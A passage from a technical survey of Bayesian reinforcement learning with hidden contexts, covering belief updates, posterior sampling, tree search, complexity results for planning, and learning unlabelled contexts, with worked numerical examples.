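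With S states and A actions there are S²A counts, and the upper bound grows roughly as the number of steps to the power S²A − 1. For two states and two actions, that is the seventh power. A problem with ten states and five actions has 500 counts, and the bound after 20 steps is about 6 × 10³⁵. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives the number of reachable augmented states after t steps as Sᵗ, which counts each order of visits separately. Bellman called this difficulty the "problem of the expanding grid", a name Duff and Barto repeat.

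This growth makes planning harder but not inference, since the agent still updates its belief with one addition per step. In most contextual MDPs, however, the belief itself is hard to compute.

### Why the exact posterior is usually out of reach

The general formula computes the posterior from the prior times the likelihood of every transition so far, so an agent can only evaluate it if it knows p_c(s′, r | s, a) for each context. A designer who has a simulator or a set of recordings, but no formula for these probabilities, has to estimate them from data, and *MATE* gives this as one reason why exact inference usually fails. Estimation errors also compound. In the ten-step example, suppose a learned model puts the success probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3 when they are really 0.8 and 0.2. Each outcome then multiplies the odds by 7/3 instead of 4, and a lead of three gives odds of about 13 to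 1 instead of 64 to 1.

Even when the likelihoods are known, the belief over a continuous context can be hard to compute, because the agent has to divide prior times likelihood by its integral over all contexts, and this integral often has no closed form. If the context is a single number, such as a friction coefficient, a grid of 100 values may be accurate enough, but ten such numbers would need 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ grid points. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) points out that a neural network makes the integral intractable even if the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, because the context enters the likelihood through the network's non-linear functions. The paper's model makes the predictions linear in the context, with learned non-linear features of the states and actions as coefficients, so updates are exact with a conjugate prior. However, the real contexts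 must fit this linear form at least approximately.

The size of the belief can also grow without limit. For some likelihoods, a few running totals are a sufficient statistic. These likelihoods form the exponential families, in which the context and the data interact only through a fixed number of products, each a function of the context times a function of the data. Normal distributions and the transition tables above both belong here. A theorem from the 1930s, due to Darmois, Koopman and Pitman, shows that under mild conditions no other family of distributions has an exact summary whose size stays fixed as independent observations accumulate. Suppose that each reward is an unknown number c plus noise. If the noise is normal with a known variance, the agent needs only the sum of the rewards and how many there were. If it follows the heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution, the posterior is proportional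 to

p(c) / Π_i (1 + (r_i − c)²),

and the agent has to keep every reward, though not their order.

A shared context links transitions that a table of counts treats as unrelated. Guez and colleagues tested this in an infinite grid where column i has an unknown parameter p_i, row j has an unknown parameter q_j, and the cell where they cross holds a reward with probability p_i·q_j. Finding a reward multiplies the posterior by p_i·q_j, which splits into a factor for the column and a factor for the row, but finding an empty cell multiplies it by 1 − p_i·q_j, which doesn't. After an empty cell, the agent can't tell whether the row's or the column's parameter is low, so anything it later finds in that row also changes its estimate of the column. Guez and colleagues had to approximate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from a distribution known only up to a constant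 factor. The same coupling makes learning faster, since an agent with independent counts has to try each action in each state.

### A short list of known contexts

None of these problems arises if the context is one of M fully specified MDPs. The belief then always consists of M numbers, and updating it after each step takes M multiplications plus the rescaling, regardless of the number of states. The coupling between transitions causes no difficulty because each context specifies all of them together.

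Silver illustrates the calculation with two identical-looking white mice, one of which is living in a pair of connected cages. From cage 1, the first mouse stays with probability 0.1 and crosses with probability 0.9. From cage 2, it crosses with probability 0.7. The second mouse's crossing probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. An observer who starts out 80 per cent sure that it is the first mouse sees six transitions: two stays in cage 1, two crossings from cage 1 and two from cage 2. Their likelihood is 0.1² × 0.9² × 0.7² = 0.00397 for the first mouse and 0.5² × 0.5² × 0.4² = 0.01 for the second. The observer's belief in the first mouse therefore falls to 0.61. (Silver prints 0.137, which doesn't follow from these figures.)

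In another example, the observer must name the mouse and loses $16 for wrongly naming the second or $5 for wrongly naming the first. The mouse is in cage 1, the observer's belief that it is the first mouse is 0.3, and the observer may pay up to a dollar each to watch as many as three more transitions. Naming the mouse at once costs $3.50 on average, while watching the next transition and then acting optimally costs about $3. Silver solved the problem by working backwards from the last permitted observation, and proved that the lowest expected cost in such problems is a piecewise linear function of the belief. Smallwood and Sondik's more general result came ten years later.

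Silver also found that the number of candidate tables determines whether the calculation is feasible. Each extra table adds a dimension to the space of beliefs, whereas an extra state only lengthens a list. Planning may therefore be hard even when inference is trivial.

### Early approximations

The simplest shortcut is to plan as if the average of the posterior were the true table. This is the certainty equivalence of Åström's example, applied to a table. Duff and Barto trace the heuristic to a 1965 MIT report by Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller, who already saw that if a very good policy looks bad at first, the agent may never try it and so never discover its mistake. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973) kept the Bayesian objective and searched through the possible plans, using the most optimistic and most pessimistic tables to bound the return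 and skip plans that could not be best.

In 2001, Duff proposed limiting the agent's memory. The policy becomes a graph with a fixed number of memory states, each with its own action, and every observed transition moves the agent from one memory state to another. A graph's expected return can be computed by solving a system of equations with one unknown for each pair of environment state and memory state. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the method works only in small problems, because many realistic problems need too many memory states.

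In 2006 Pascal Poupart and co-authors used the shape of the value function in an algorithm called BEETLE. For a fixed table θ, the probability of a path is a product of entries of θ, so the expected return of any complete plan is a polynomial in those entries. For example, a path with two stays under the same action has probability θ². Under a uniform prior the average of θ² is 1/3, which matches the 1/2 × 2/3 obtained from the counts. The optimal value is the highest average of any of these polynomials under the current belief. This extends Smallwood and Sondik's result from a finite list of contexts to a continuum of tables.

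The number of terms in the polynomials grows exponentially with the horizon, so BEETLE replaces each polynomial with a combination of a few fixed functions and plans only for beliefs that came up in random simulations. Its tests covered small problems. For larger ones, the designer had to restrict the unknowns to a few important probabilities or assume that some probabilities were equal.

### Posterior sampling

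In 2000, Malcolm Strens proposed a method that needs much less computation. The agent draws one table at random from its posterior, solves it as an ordinary MDP, follows the solution for a while and then draws again. Sometimes the agent draws a table that might be very good, and so tries it out. As the posterior narrows, the sampled tables become more like the true one. The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and for problems with a single state it is known as Thompson sampling.

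Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave the method its first performance guarantee. Their agent restarts every τ steps in the same unknown MDP and draws a new table at each restart, so a whole run with many restarts corresponds to one episode of a contextual MDP. They measured regret, the total expected reward the agent loses compared with the informed policy. Averaged over the prior, the regret after T steps is at most of order

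τ · S · √(A·T),

apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. The proof rests on the fact that, given the history, the sampled table and the true one have the same distribution. On average, the agent's forecast of its return in the sampled table is thus equal to the informed policy's return in the true one. The regret then comes down to how wrong the agent is about the policy it is actually following, and it observes that policy's results.

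In simulations, posterior sampling did much better than its bound would suggest. One test was RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent can drift downstream for a small reward or swim against the current for a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps, with a restart every 20 steps, posterior sampling had a total regret of about 69. UCRL2, an algorithm with a similar guarantee that plans for the most favourable MDP consistent with its data, had a total regret of about 1,260.

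However, Osband and colleagues state that their method is "neither Bayes-optimal, nor a direct approximation of this". The ten-step example shows part of the resulting loss. An agent that samples a context only once, at the start, is right half the time and earns 5.0 on average, the same as a memoryless policy. An agent that draws a new context before every step averages 7.01, still less than the 7.21 of the agent that follows the lead. The resampling agent earns less because it sometimes acts on the less likely context, which gains it no extra information because both actions are equally informative.

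The loss can be far larger when an agent must use a step to get information, because posterior sampling never chooses an action solely for the information it gives. Suppose that a prize is behind one of 100 doors and that reading a map showing the right door takes one step. In every context the best action is to open the right door, so an agent that plans for a sampled context never reads the map. It opens doors one after another and needs 50.5 steps on average, while an agent that reads the map first needs two.

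The method must represent the posterior and solve the sampled MDP, which is straightforward when the MDP fits in a moderately sized table. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the method to problems too large for tables by learning an approximate model.

### Tree search through future beliefs

Guez and colleagues returned to the Bayes-optimal policy with an algorithm called Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP). Before each real action, BAMCP simulates many possible futures from the current state and belief, rather than working out a policy for every possible belief in advance. It stores these futures in a tree whose branches are the actions and the states that follow.

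Each simulation begins by drawing one table from the current posterior, and this table generates all the transitions in that simulation. At each point h in the tree, the algorithm picks the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c·√(log N(h) / N(h, a)),

where Q is the average return of that action so far, N counts visits and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that few simulations have tried. On reaching the edge of the tree, the simulation adds a new point and continues with a simple fixed rule. It then uses the resulting return to update the averages along its path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root.

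The tree accounts for future learning even though the simulations never apply Bayes' rule after the start. In the ten-step example, half the simulations draw context A and half draw B. A first action of "left" is rewarded in 80 per cent of the A simulations and 20 per cent of the B simulations. So 80 per cent of the simulations that continue from a rewarded "left" are in context A, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives. Guez and colleagues proved that this match holds at every point in the tree, and that the estimated values converge to those of the Bayes-optimal policy, up to a chosen numerical precision, as the number of simulations grows.

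"Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search" compares BAMCP with seven other methods on four standard test problems, though some methods have results for only two of them. Its results table gives the average total reward with its confidence interval.

| Problem | BAMCP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 387.6 ± 1.5 | 386 ± 0 (exploration bonus) |
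| 5 × 5 grid | 72.9 ± 3 | 67.5 ± 3 (exploration bonus) |
| 10 × 10 grid | 32.7 ± 3 | 21.8 ± 2 (several sampled tables, combined optimistically) |
| Maze, 264 states | 965.2 ± 73 | 817.6 ± 29 (value of information one step ahead) |

BAMCP had the highest average on all four problems, but its lead is clear only on the two larger ones. The maze result for the value-of-information method comes from Strens's earlier paper, which gave no computing times. BAMCP also needed less tuning than its rivals. The exploration-bonus method, which adds a reward for rarely tried actions, performed best with a different bonus on each problem.

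Drawing only the parts of a table that a simulation uses also made planning in the maze 35 times faster. This is essential on the infinite grid, because a complete table would have infinitely many entries. There the agent collected more reward when it planned for longer, and less when Guez and colleagues gave it a wrong prior that swapped the parameters for rows and columns.

The convergence guarantee doesn't limit how long the search may take. If the best plan lies behind a region of low rewards, the search can leave it unexplored for a long time. The search also needs samples from the posterior at its root, so the agent does inference less often, but the inference is no easier. *VariBASed* (De Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines planning by simulation with a neural network trained to approximate the belief.

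## 1987 to 2026: how hard the optimal policy is to compute

An agent with a short list of fully specified contexts can update its belief easily, but it still has to find a good action for every combination of state and belief it may reach. The Bellman equation defines these actions but does not show how long it takes to compute them.

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in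 NP is also in PSPACE.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but most computer scientists expect that it is. If so, no algorithm can solve a PSPACE-hard problem in polynomial time on every input.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning is P-complete in an ordinary MDP and PSPACE-complete when states are partially observed. A contextual MDP is a POMDP whose hidden part never changes, but planning in one over a finite horizon is no easier than in the general case.

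### From logic to hidden contexts

The proof translates quantified satisfiability, a PSPACE-complete problem in logic, into a planning problem. The logical formula has true-or-false variables and clauses such as "u₁ or not u₂", each of which holds if at least one of its parts does. Two players set the variables in a fixed order. The first player tries to make every clause true, and the second tries to prevent this. The problem is to decide whether the first player can always succeed.

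Steimle's *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity* (2019) applies this proof to contextual MDPs, which it calls multi-model MDPs, and credits Yann Le Tallec's 2007 thesis with doing so first. Each clause becomes a context, so the agent doesn't know which clause it has to satisfy. The agent goes through the variables in order and sets the first player's variables, while a fair coin sets the second player's. The visible state shows the current variable, its value, and whether the hidden clause is true yet. If the clause is still false at the end, the agent incurs a cost of 1. The agent can achieve an expected cost of zero exactly when the first player can always succeed, because any sequence of coin tosses that defeats the agent has positive probability.

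The agent might seem to learn too much by seeing whether its clause is true. But once the clause is true, the agent has nothing left to do. Until then, it sees the same thing in every context whose clause is still false, namely the values so far and the fact that they haven't been enough. Its choices can therefore depend only on those values, like the first player's, and the same choices have to work for every clause. (The argument needs a true clause to stay true, which the transitions printed in the thesis don't always ensure.)

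For example, suppose the clauses are "u₁ or u₂" and "not u₁ or not u₂". If the coin sets u₁ first, the agent can always succeed by giving u₂ the opposite value. If the agent has to set u₂ first, either choice satisfies only one clause. The other clause is the hidden one with probability ½, and the coin then leaves it false with probability ½, so the expected cost is ¼.

The proof depends on the coin tosses. With n of them, the agent may need a different response to each of 2ⁿ sequences, and a policy that lists all the responses is too long to check. If nothing in any context is random, a deterministic policy produces at most one history per context, so it can be written as M action sequences, and planning is only NP-complete. Bovy, Probine and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) that the same is true when the agent maximizes its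 worst-case return.

Chadès and colleagues proved PSPACE-completeness starting from a different problem, state disambiguation, which is to identify the true state of the world by asking at most N questions. Each answer narrows the possibilities to a known subset, and if several answers are correct, one is chosen at random. They translate this problem by making the true state the context and the latest answer the visible state, and by giving a reward only for naming the context correctly at the end. Planning can therefore be PSPACE-hard even if the agent only has to identify the context.

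### The best memoryless policy

One way to simplify the problem is to look only for the best memoryless policy. Steimle had a practical reason to do so, since physicians can easily follow a treatment guideline that depends only on measurements from the current visit, such as blood pressure.

Steimle proves that this problem is still NP-hard, using formulas in which one player sets all the variables and each clause has three parts. Each variable becomes a state, in which the agent chooses "true" or "false", and each clause again becomes a context. A choice that makes the hidden clause true ends the episode with no penalty, while any other choice leads to the next variable. An agent that runs out of variables receives a penalty of 1. A memoryless policy therefore assigns a value to each variable, and it avoids the penalty in every context exactly when it makes every clause true. Memory wouldn't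 help here, because the agent always reaches a variable by the same path. The problem is hard because one set of choices has to work in every context.

The problem is no harder than NP if the policy may depend on the time step. Steimle shows that some deterministic policy is then optimal, and a computer can quickly check that policy's return in each context. If the policy may depend only on the state, randomising can help, as the coin toss did in Spaan's two-state example.

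Kwon and colleagues state without proof that with M equally likely contexts, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of the optimum. This holds if no reward is negative, and the proof is short. Let V_c be the informed policy's return in context c, and let k be the context where this return is highest. No policy can earn more than V_c in context c, so the optimum V* satisfies

V* ≤ (1/M) Σ_c V_c ≤ V_k.

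Context k on its own is an ordinary MDP, so some memoryless policy earns V_k in it. An agent that follows this policy in every episode earns V_k with probability 1/M and at least 0 otherwise. Its expected return is therefore at least V_k/M, which is at least V*/M.

The guarantee also holds when the contexts aren't equally likely. If k is instead the context with the highest p(c)·V_c, the same policy earns at least p(k)·V_k, while V* is at most M·p(k)·V_k. Such a policy is easy to find by solving M ordinary MDPs and comparing the results. Finding the best memoryless policy, which may be much better, is NP-hard.

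An example from Steimle shows that the guarantee can't be improved for two contexts. Each context takes the agent through a different state to the same junction, where one action earns 1 in the first context and the other earns 1 in the second. An agent that remembers the earlier state always earns 1. The best memoryless agent earns, on average, the larger of the two prior probabilities, which is ½ if they are equal. With M equally likely contexts and M actions at the junction, it earns 1/M.

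Negative rewards remove the guarantee. If the wrong action at the two-way junction gives a reward of −1, a memoryless agent earns 0 on average with equal priors, while an agent with memory still earns 1. In other problems, the loss is much smaller than the guarantee allows. In the ten-step example, the memoryless agent earns 5.0 out of 7.21, or 69 per cent.

### Planning for selected beliefs

Another approach lets the agent keep its memory but plans for only some of its possible beliefs. Point-based value iteration works backwards from the last step, like Smallwood and Sondik's method, but keeps only the plans that are best at a chosen set of beliefs. Kwon and colleagues report that if these beliefs form a grid with spacing ε, the resulting policy loses at most εH² over a horizon of H steps. The running time is of order

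(1/ε)^{O(M)} · H · S · A,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The time therefore grows in proportion to the number of states but exponentially with the number of contexts.

For example, with a horizon of ten steps and a permitted loss of 0.5, ε has to be 0.005. A grid with this spacing has 201 beliefs for two contexts, 20,301 for three, about 70 million for five, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ for ten.

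Practical solvers skip most of these beliefs and use ones that come up in simulated episodes. In the ten-step example, the agent can reach only 19 beliefs before its last action, one for each lead d from −9 to 9.

The timings that Chadès and colleagues report for two versions of their Gouldian finch problem show how much the number of contexts matters. One version has 2 contexts and the 162 state-context pairs mentioned earlier, and a point-based solver took 19 seconds to bring the difference between successive value functions below 0.001. The other has 4 contexts but only 8 pairs, and after half an hour the difference was still 0.055. The versions differ in other ways too, but the result fits Silver's observation that each extra candidate table adds a dimension to the space of beliefs.

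Both times come from a solver that keeps the visible state separate from the context, which saves a lot of computation when there are many visible states. On the version with 162 pairs, an exact solver that didn't separate them took 704 seconds to plan four steps ahead, while one that did took 0.59 seconds. But *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems* (Peron et al., 2017) still reported very slow convergence on all but trivial problems.

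### Transitions that reveal the context

Without a time limit, a hidden context is easier to plan for than a general hidden state. In 2014, Jean-François Raskin and Ocan Sankur introduced the multi-environment MDP, a contextual MDP with no horizon or discount in which the agent tries to satisfy a condition on an infinite run, such as eventually reaching a target state. For general POMDPs, many questions about such goals are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly for every input. One such question is whether the agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes. When only the context is hidden, this question is PSPACE-complete, according to Raskin's 2026 survey, *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. If the number of contexts is fixed, an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time.

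A simpler question is whether the agent can succeed with probability exactly 1. The answer depends only on which transitions are possible in each context, not on how likely they are. A transition is revealing if it can happen in some contexts but not in others. The first move in Steimle's junction example is revealing because it leads to a different state in each context.

The agent tracks the set K of contexts that are compatible with everything it has seen. After a revealing transition, it removes every context in which that transition is impossible. The pair (s, K) can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP. With M contexts, K can take at most 2^M − 1 values, so for a fixed M the number of pairs grows linearly with the number of states. With ten contexts, there are up to 1,023 sets, but K can shrink at most nine times in a run. An algorithm can therefore work through the sets one at a time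 and reuse its memory, which keeps the problem within PSPACE.

If no transition is revealing, the agent has to infer the context from how often different transitions occur. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates this with a card game. A deck contains two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the context is which card is duplicated. The agent can draw any number of times before it names the duplicated card. Each draw shows that card with probability 2/3, so each draw either doubles or halves the odds that a given card is the duplicated one.

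Starting from even odds, an agent that draws until one card leads by seven is right with probability 128/129, or 99.2 per cent. Waiting for a larger lead brings this probability closer to 1 but never to 1, because any finite series of draws can mislead. For every policy there is a better one, so the game has no optimal policy.

Sometimes the agent can also learn from what hasn't happened. In another of Raskin's examples, the agent can repeat an action that eventually takes it to a good state in the first context but never in the second. If it hasn't reached that state after many attempts, it is almost certainly in the second context and can switch to the action that succeeds there.

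### An optimal policy that needs unlimited memory

In the card game, the agent decides when to stop collecting evidence. Raskin's survey also includes an example from the 2014 paper in which chance determines when the agent stops. In state s, the agent repeats an action that either leaves it in s, takes it to a state t and back, or takes it to a state u. In u it must commit to an action, and the right one depends on the context.

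The survey does not specify the probabilities. Suppose the two contexts are equally likely, and that staying in s, visiting t and moving to u have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in context A, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 in context B. Each stay in s doubles the odds of A, and each visit to t halves them. Moving to u is equally likely in both contexts, so it does not change the odds. The agent should therefore track the number of stays minus the number of visits to t. When it reaches u, it should choose the action for A if this difference is positive and the action for B if it is negative. It then chooses correctly with probability 0.783.

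The agent will reach u eventually, but it may first spend any number of steps in s and t, so the lead has no upper limit. An agent with finitely many memory states must therefore be in the same memory state for two leads that are at least two apart, say 4 and 10. If it then visits t five times in a row, the leads become −1 and 5, which require different actions. But the agent's memory state is still the same in both cases, so it chooses the same action. It therefore makes the wrong choice after some history that has positive probability, so its expected result is below the optimum.

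Exact optimality requires unlimited memory here, but the loss from limiting memory can be very small. If the agent's counter stops at 5 and −5, it needs 11 memory states and is right with probability 0.782. If the counter stops at 1 and −1, the probability is 0.683.

### Entropy and unlikely contexts

Bordais and Raskin use the same idea to approximate the value of any such problem when the context has a known prior. Their analysis starts from the entropy of the belief,

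H(b) = −Σ_c b(c) · log₂ b(c),

which measures the agent's uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if the agent is certain of the context and 1 if two contexts are equally likely. When the context is constant, the expected entropy never rises, whatever the agent does.

In their card example, the prior is ¼ that card 1 has the duplicate and ¾ that card 2 does. If the agent draws card 2, its belief in the second context becomes

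(¾ · ⅔) / (¼ · ⅓ + ¾ · ⅔) = 6/7.

If the agent draws card 1, its belief in the second context falls to 3/5. The entropy of its belief is 0.811 bits before the draw, 0.592 after card 2 and 0.971 after card 1, so a surprising card can make the agent less certain. But the draw lowers the entropy on average, to 0.750 bits, because card 2 has probability 7/12 and card 1 has probability 5/12.

The argument that showed why free information can't hurt also applies here, but the graph of entropy bends downwards instead of upwards, so the expected entropy can only fall or stay the same. In a general POMDP, the hidden state can also change, so the expected entropy can rise, as it does when Spaan's robot moves an uncertain distance along its corridor.

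Bordais and Raskin proved that a POMDP has non-increasing expected entropy exactly when an agent that knows the hidden state can never lose track of it. A computer can check this condition in polynomial time. It can also convert any POMDP that meets the condition into a contextual MDP with the same value, although the result may be exponentially larger.

Their approximation relies on two further facts, the first being that similar beliefs have similar optimal values. If the agent maximises its probability of success, changing its belief from b to b′ changes the optimal value by at most ½ Σ_c |b(c) − b′(c)|. A planner can therefore drop a context that has probability 0.01 under the belief and rescale the others, and the optimal value will change by at most 0.01.

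Second, the agent's belief in some context will usually become small enough to drop. An action is distinguishing in a given state if its transition probabilities there differ between contexts. The outcome of such an action favours the true context on average. Bordais and Raskin proved an upper bound on how many distinguishing actions the agent must take before its belief in some context is almost certain to have fallen below a given threshold. The bound holds for every policy, even though the agent's choices make successive outcomes depend on each other. In the card game, the true card's lead grows on average by one every three draws. Starting from even odds, the agent needs about 30 draws before its belief in one of the contexts falls below 0.001.

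The algorithm is recursive. If only one context is left, it solves an ordinary MDP. If there are several, it updates the belief after each distinguishing transition and calculates the probability of success from there. It replaces the transition with one that wins immediately with that probability and otherwise loses. The belief doesn't change between distinguishing transitions, so the remaining problem is an ordinary MDP. When the belief in some context is small enough, or the agent has taken the maximum number of distinguishing actions, the algorithm drops the least likely context and continues with the others.

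This algorithm approximates the value to any chosen precision, which no algorithm can do for every POMDP with these goals. How much memory it needs depends on how the input represents probabilities. If expressing a probability of 1/1,000 takes an input of length 1,000, the approximation problem is in PSPACE. With ordinary binary numbers, the algorithm may need exponential space, because a few digits can describe two contexts that are almost identical. For example, if the duplicated card came up with probability 0.501 instead of 2/3, the agent would need about 860,000 draws instead of 30. Both planning and learning are therefore faster when the contexts are clearly separated.

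Even with two contexts, approximating the value is NP-hard if the required precision is part of the input. Deciding whether the agent can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, however, takes polynomial time for two contexts.

### Average-case and worst-case planning

The prior doesn't affect whether the agent can succeed with probability 1, or arbitrarily close to it, as long as every context has a positive probability. This is because a policy can succeed almost always on average only if it does so in every context. For lower success probabilities, the average-case and worst-case objectives can lead to very different policies.

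Suppose the agent in the card game has to name a card after a single draw. With the prior of ¼ and ¾, its belief in the second context is 6/7 or 3/5 after the draw, so card 2 is the better guess either way. The best average-case policy always names card 2, which wins with probability ¾ overall but never wins in the first context. An agent that names whichever card it draws wins with probability 2/3 in both contexts, which is the best possible worst-case result.

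Bordais and Raskin proved that the best worst-case value equals the lowest average-case value over all priors. In the single-draw game, if the first context has prior probability p, the average-case value is the largest of 2/3, p and 1 − p. Its minimum is 2/3, reached when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, so the best worst-case value is also 2/3. A planner can therefore approximate the worst-case value by solving the average-case problem for a fine grid of priors. This takes at most exponential space, whereas an earlier method from 2025 took doubly exponential space.

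The worst-case objective may also require a random policy, whereas randomising never helps when there is a prior over contexts. In the simplest of Raskin's examples, one action succeeds only in the first context and the other only in the second. Always choosing the same action gives a worst-case success probability of 0, while choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives ½.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* shows that, with n contexts, the agent can reach the best worst-case return by choosing at random from at most n deterministic policies at the start and following its choice throughout. This result helps prove that the finite-horizon worst-case problem is PSPACE-complete, like the average-case one. The policies in the mixture don't have to be optimal in any context. In one example with two contexts, a coin toss between each context's best action guarantees an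 expected reward of 0.5, while a coin toss between two other actions, neither of which is best in either context, guarantees 0.75.

This worst case is milder than the one in a robust MDP, where an adversary can choose new transition probabilities at every step and the agent cannot use the adversary's past choices to predict the next one. If the adversary in the ten-step example could choose the context after seeing each action, it could hold the agent to 0.2 per step, or 2.0 in total. With a fixed context, the agent can guarantee an expected total of 7.21.

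### Results from October 2026

In October 2026, Bovy and colleagues studied how restrictions on the contexts and on the agent's memory affect worst-case planning over a finite horizon. They found that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if all contexts have the same dynamics and differ only in the label that each state shows the agent. The agent then knows the dynamics but not which state each label stands for.

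They also showed that the worst-case objective makes it harder to find the best memoryless policy. With a prior over contexts, the problem is NP-complete if the policy may depend on the time step. Under the worst-case objective, it is complete for ∃ℝ, a class between NP and PSPACE. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

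A memoryless agent's expected reward is a polynomial in its action probabilities because the agent has to make a separate random choice at each step. Suppose the agent moves twice and earns 1 for going left both times in context A, or right both times in context B. The states don't show what it did first. An agent with memory can toss a coin once and go the same way twice, which earns ½ on average in either context. A memoryless agent goes left with probability x on the first step and y on the second. It earns xy on average in A and (1 − x)(1 − y) in B, so it can guarantee at most ¼.

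Giving the agent more memory can make its policy easier to compute. Bovy and colleagues considered agents that receive no informative observations during the episode. If such an agent has at least as many memory states as there are contexts, planning is NP-complete, because the agent can choose an action sequence at the start and store that choice in memory. If the number of memory states is limited to a fixed fraction of the number of contexts, even a fraction just below 1, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete.

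When observations are informative and part of each context's state is also hidden, as many memory states as contexts are no longer enough to make planning NP-complete. The agent may need all its memory to keep track of what it observes, leaving none to coordinate its random choices. Bovy and colleagues leave open whether more memory would make this problem NP-complete.

The exact problem without a time limit is also open. Raskin asks whether an algorithm can always decide if the agent's best probability of reaching a target is at least a given threshold, and knows of no answer for either the average-case or the worst-case objective. Approximations can't always settle this, because the true value may equal the threshold or be closer to it than the chosen precision.

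## 2013 to 2026: learning contexts that are never labelled

A planner that knows every context's transition probabilities may still need exponential time to find the optimal policy. Often, the agent must also learn these probabilities from episodes that are not labelled by context. For example, an agent learning from a website's click logs is not told how each type of visitor behaves or which visitors are of the same type. It could estimate each type's behaviour if the episodes were already grouped by type, or group the episodes if it already knew how each type behaves.

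How many episodes the agent needs depends largely on how different the contexts are. For two contexts c and c′, a state s and an action a, the separation is

δ = ½ Σ_{s′} |p_c(s′ | s, a) − p_{c′}(s′ | s, a)|.

It is 0 if the contexts behave identically there and 1 if they have no next state in common. If rewards count as part of the outcome, the two contexts in the ten-step example have a separation of 0.6 under either action. (Some papers leave out the ½, so their δ is twice as large.)

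### Clustering long episodes

Emma Brunskill and Lihong Li gave an early solution in *Sample Complexity of Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their learner groups episodes by context, then estimates each context's dynamics from its group. The contexts need to differ only at some state-action pairs, but the agent must visit every pair many times within a single episode. Kwon and colleagues put the required episode length at S²A/δ² steps or more, ignoring constants, for S states and A actions. With 15 states, 3 actions and δ = 0.2, this is about 17,000 steps. The agent must also be able to reach any state from any other within a bounded time.

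Hallak and colleagues divided the work into four steps, which they called cluster, explore, classify and exploit:

1. Cluster all earlier episodes into K groups, and estimate one model from each group.
2. At the start of a new episode, explore for a while to gather evidence about its context.
3. Classify the episode by assigning it to the model that fits this evidence best.
4. Exploit that model by following its optimal policy until the episode ends.

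The learner repeats the clustering after each batch of episodes. In the version that Hallak and colleagues analysed, it explores by choosing actions at random for a fixed number of steps, then picks the model closest to the transition frequencies it has observed. Each context must account for a minimum share of the episodes, and the contexts must differ at every state-action pair. Actions that separate the contexts faster would shorten the exploration, but Hallak and colleagues left open how to find them when the models are uncertain.

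In a test with 5 random contexts, 100 states, 2 actions and 100 episodes, the clustering step failed completely below about 4,000 steps per episode and almost always succeeded at 8,000. Those lengths give an average of 20 and 40 visits to each of the 200 state-action pairs. When the episodes were too short, adding more of them didn't help, because the method first reduces each episode to its own table of transition frequencies, and having more tables doesn't make them easier to cluster if each one is mostly noise.

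*Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025) studies only the clustering step, for processes without actions. In this setting, a method succeeds if it is likely to mislabel at most a given fraction of the episodes. That fraction can depend on the number and length of the episodes and on how quickly each process moves around its state space.

Clustering helps only if the agent can identify a context quickly. Hallak and colleagues compare it with learning every episode from scratch, which gives a regret of order √T in an episode of T steps. With many episodes, clustering is better if identification takes fewer than about √T steps, or 100 steps when T is 10,000.

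Even with a perfect clustering, the learner loses reward in every episode while it identifies the new context, so its regret against the informed policy always grows linearly with the number of episodes. Most later papers instead compare the learner with the best policy that also has to infer the context. Regret against this policy measures only the reward lost because the learner does not yet know the models, so it can grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

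### A hidden action sequence

If episodes are short and contexts can be arbitrarily similar, the learner may need an enormous number of episodes. Kwon and colleagues proved this using a set of contexts with one hidden correct sequence of actions. In the version with three equally likely contexts, an episode lasts three steps, each with one correct action. The table shows which contexts let the episode continue.

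| Step | If the agent takes the right action | If it takes any other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contexts 1 and 2 continue, 3 stops | Contexts 2 and 3 continue, 1 stops |
| 2 | Contexts 1 and 3 continue, 2 stops | Context 2 continues, 1 and 3 stop |
| 3 | Context 1 gives a reward of 1, the others give 0 | All contexts give 0 |

Whatever the agent does, the episode continues past the first step with probability 2/3 and, if it does, past the second with probability 1/2. The agent therefore learns nothing from how far it gets. A sequence with two right actions out of three produces the same observations, equally often, as one with none. The agent can find the right sequence only by trying sequences one at a time. With ten actions there are 1,000 sequences, and the agent reaches the last step in one episode out of three, so the search takes about 1,500 episodes on average. With six contexts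 and six steps, it takes about 3 million.

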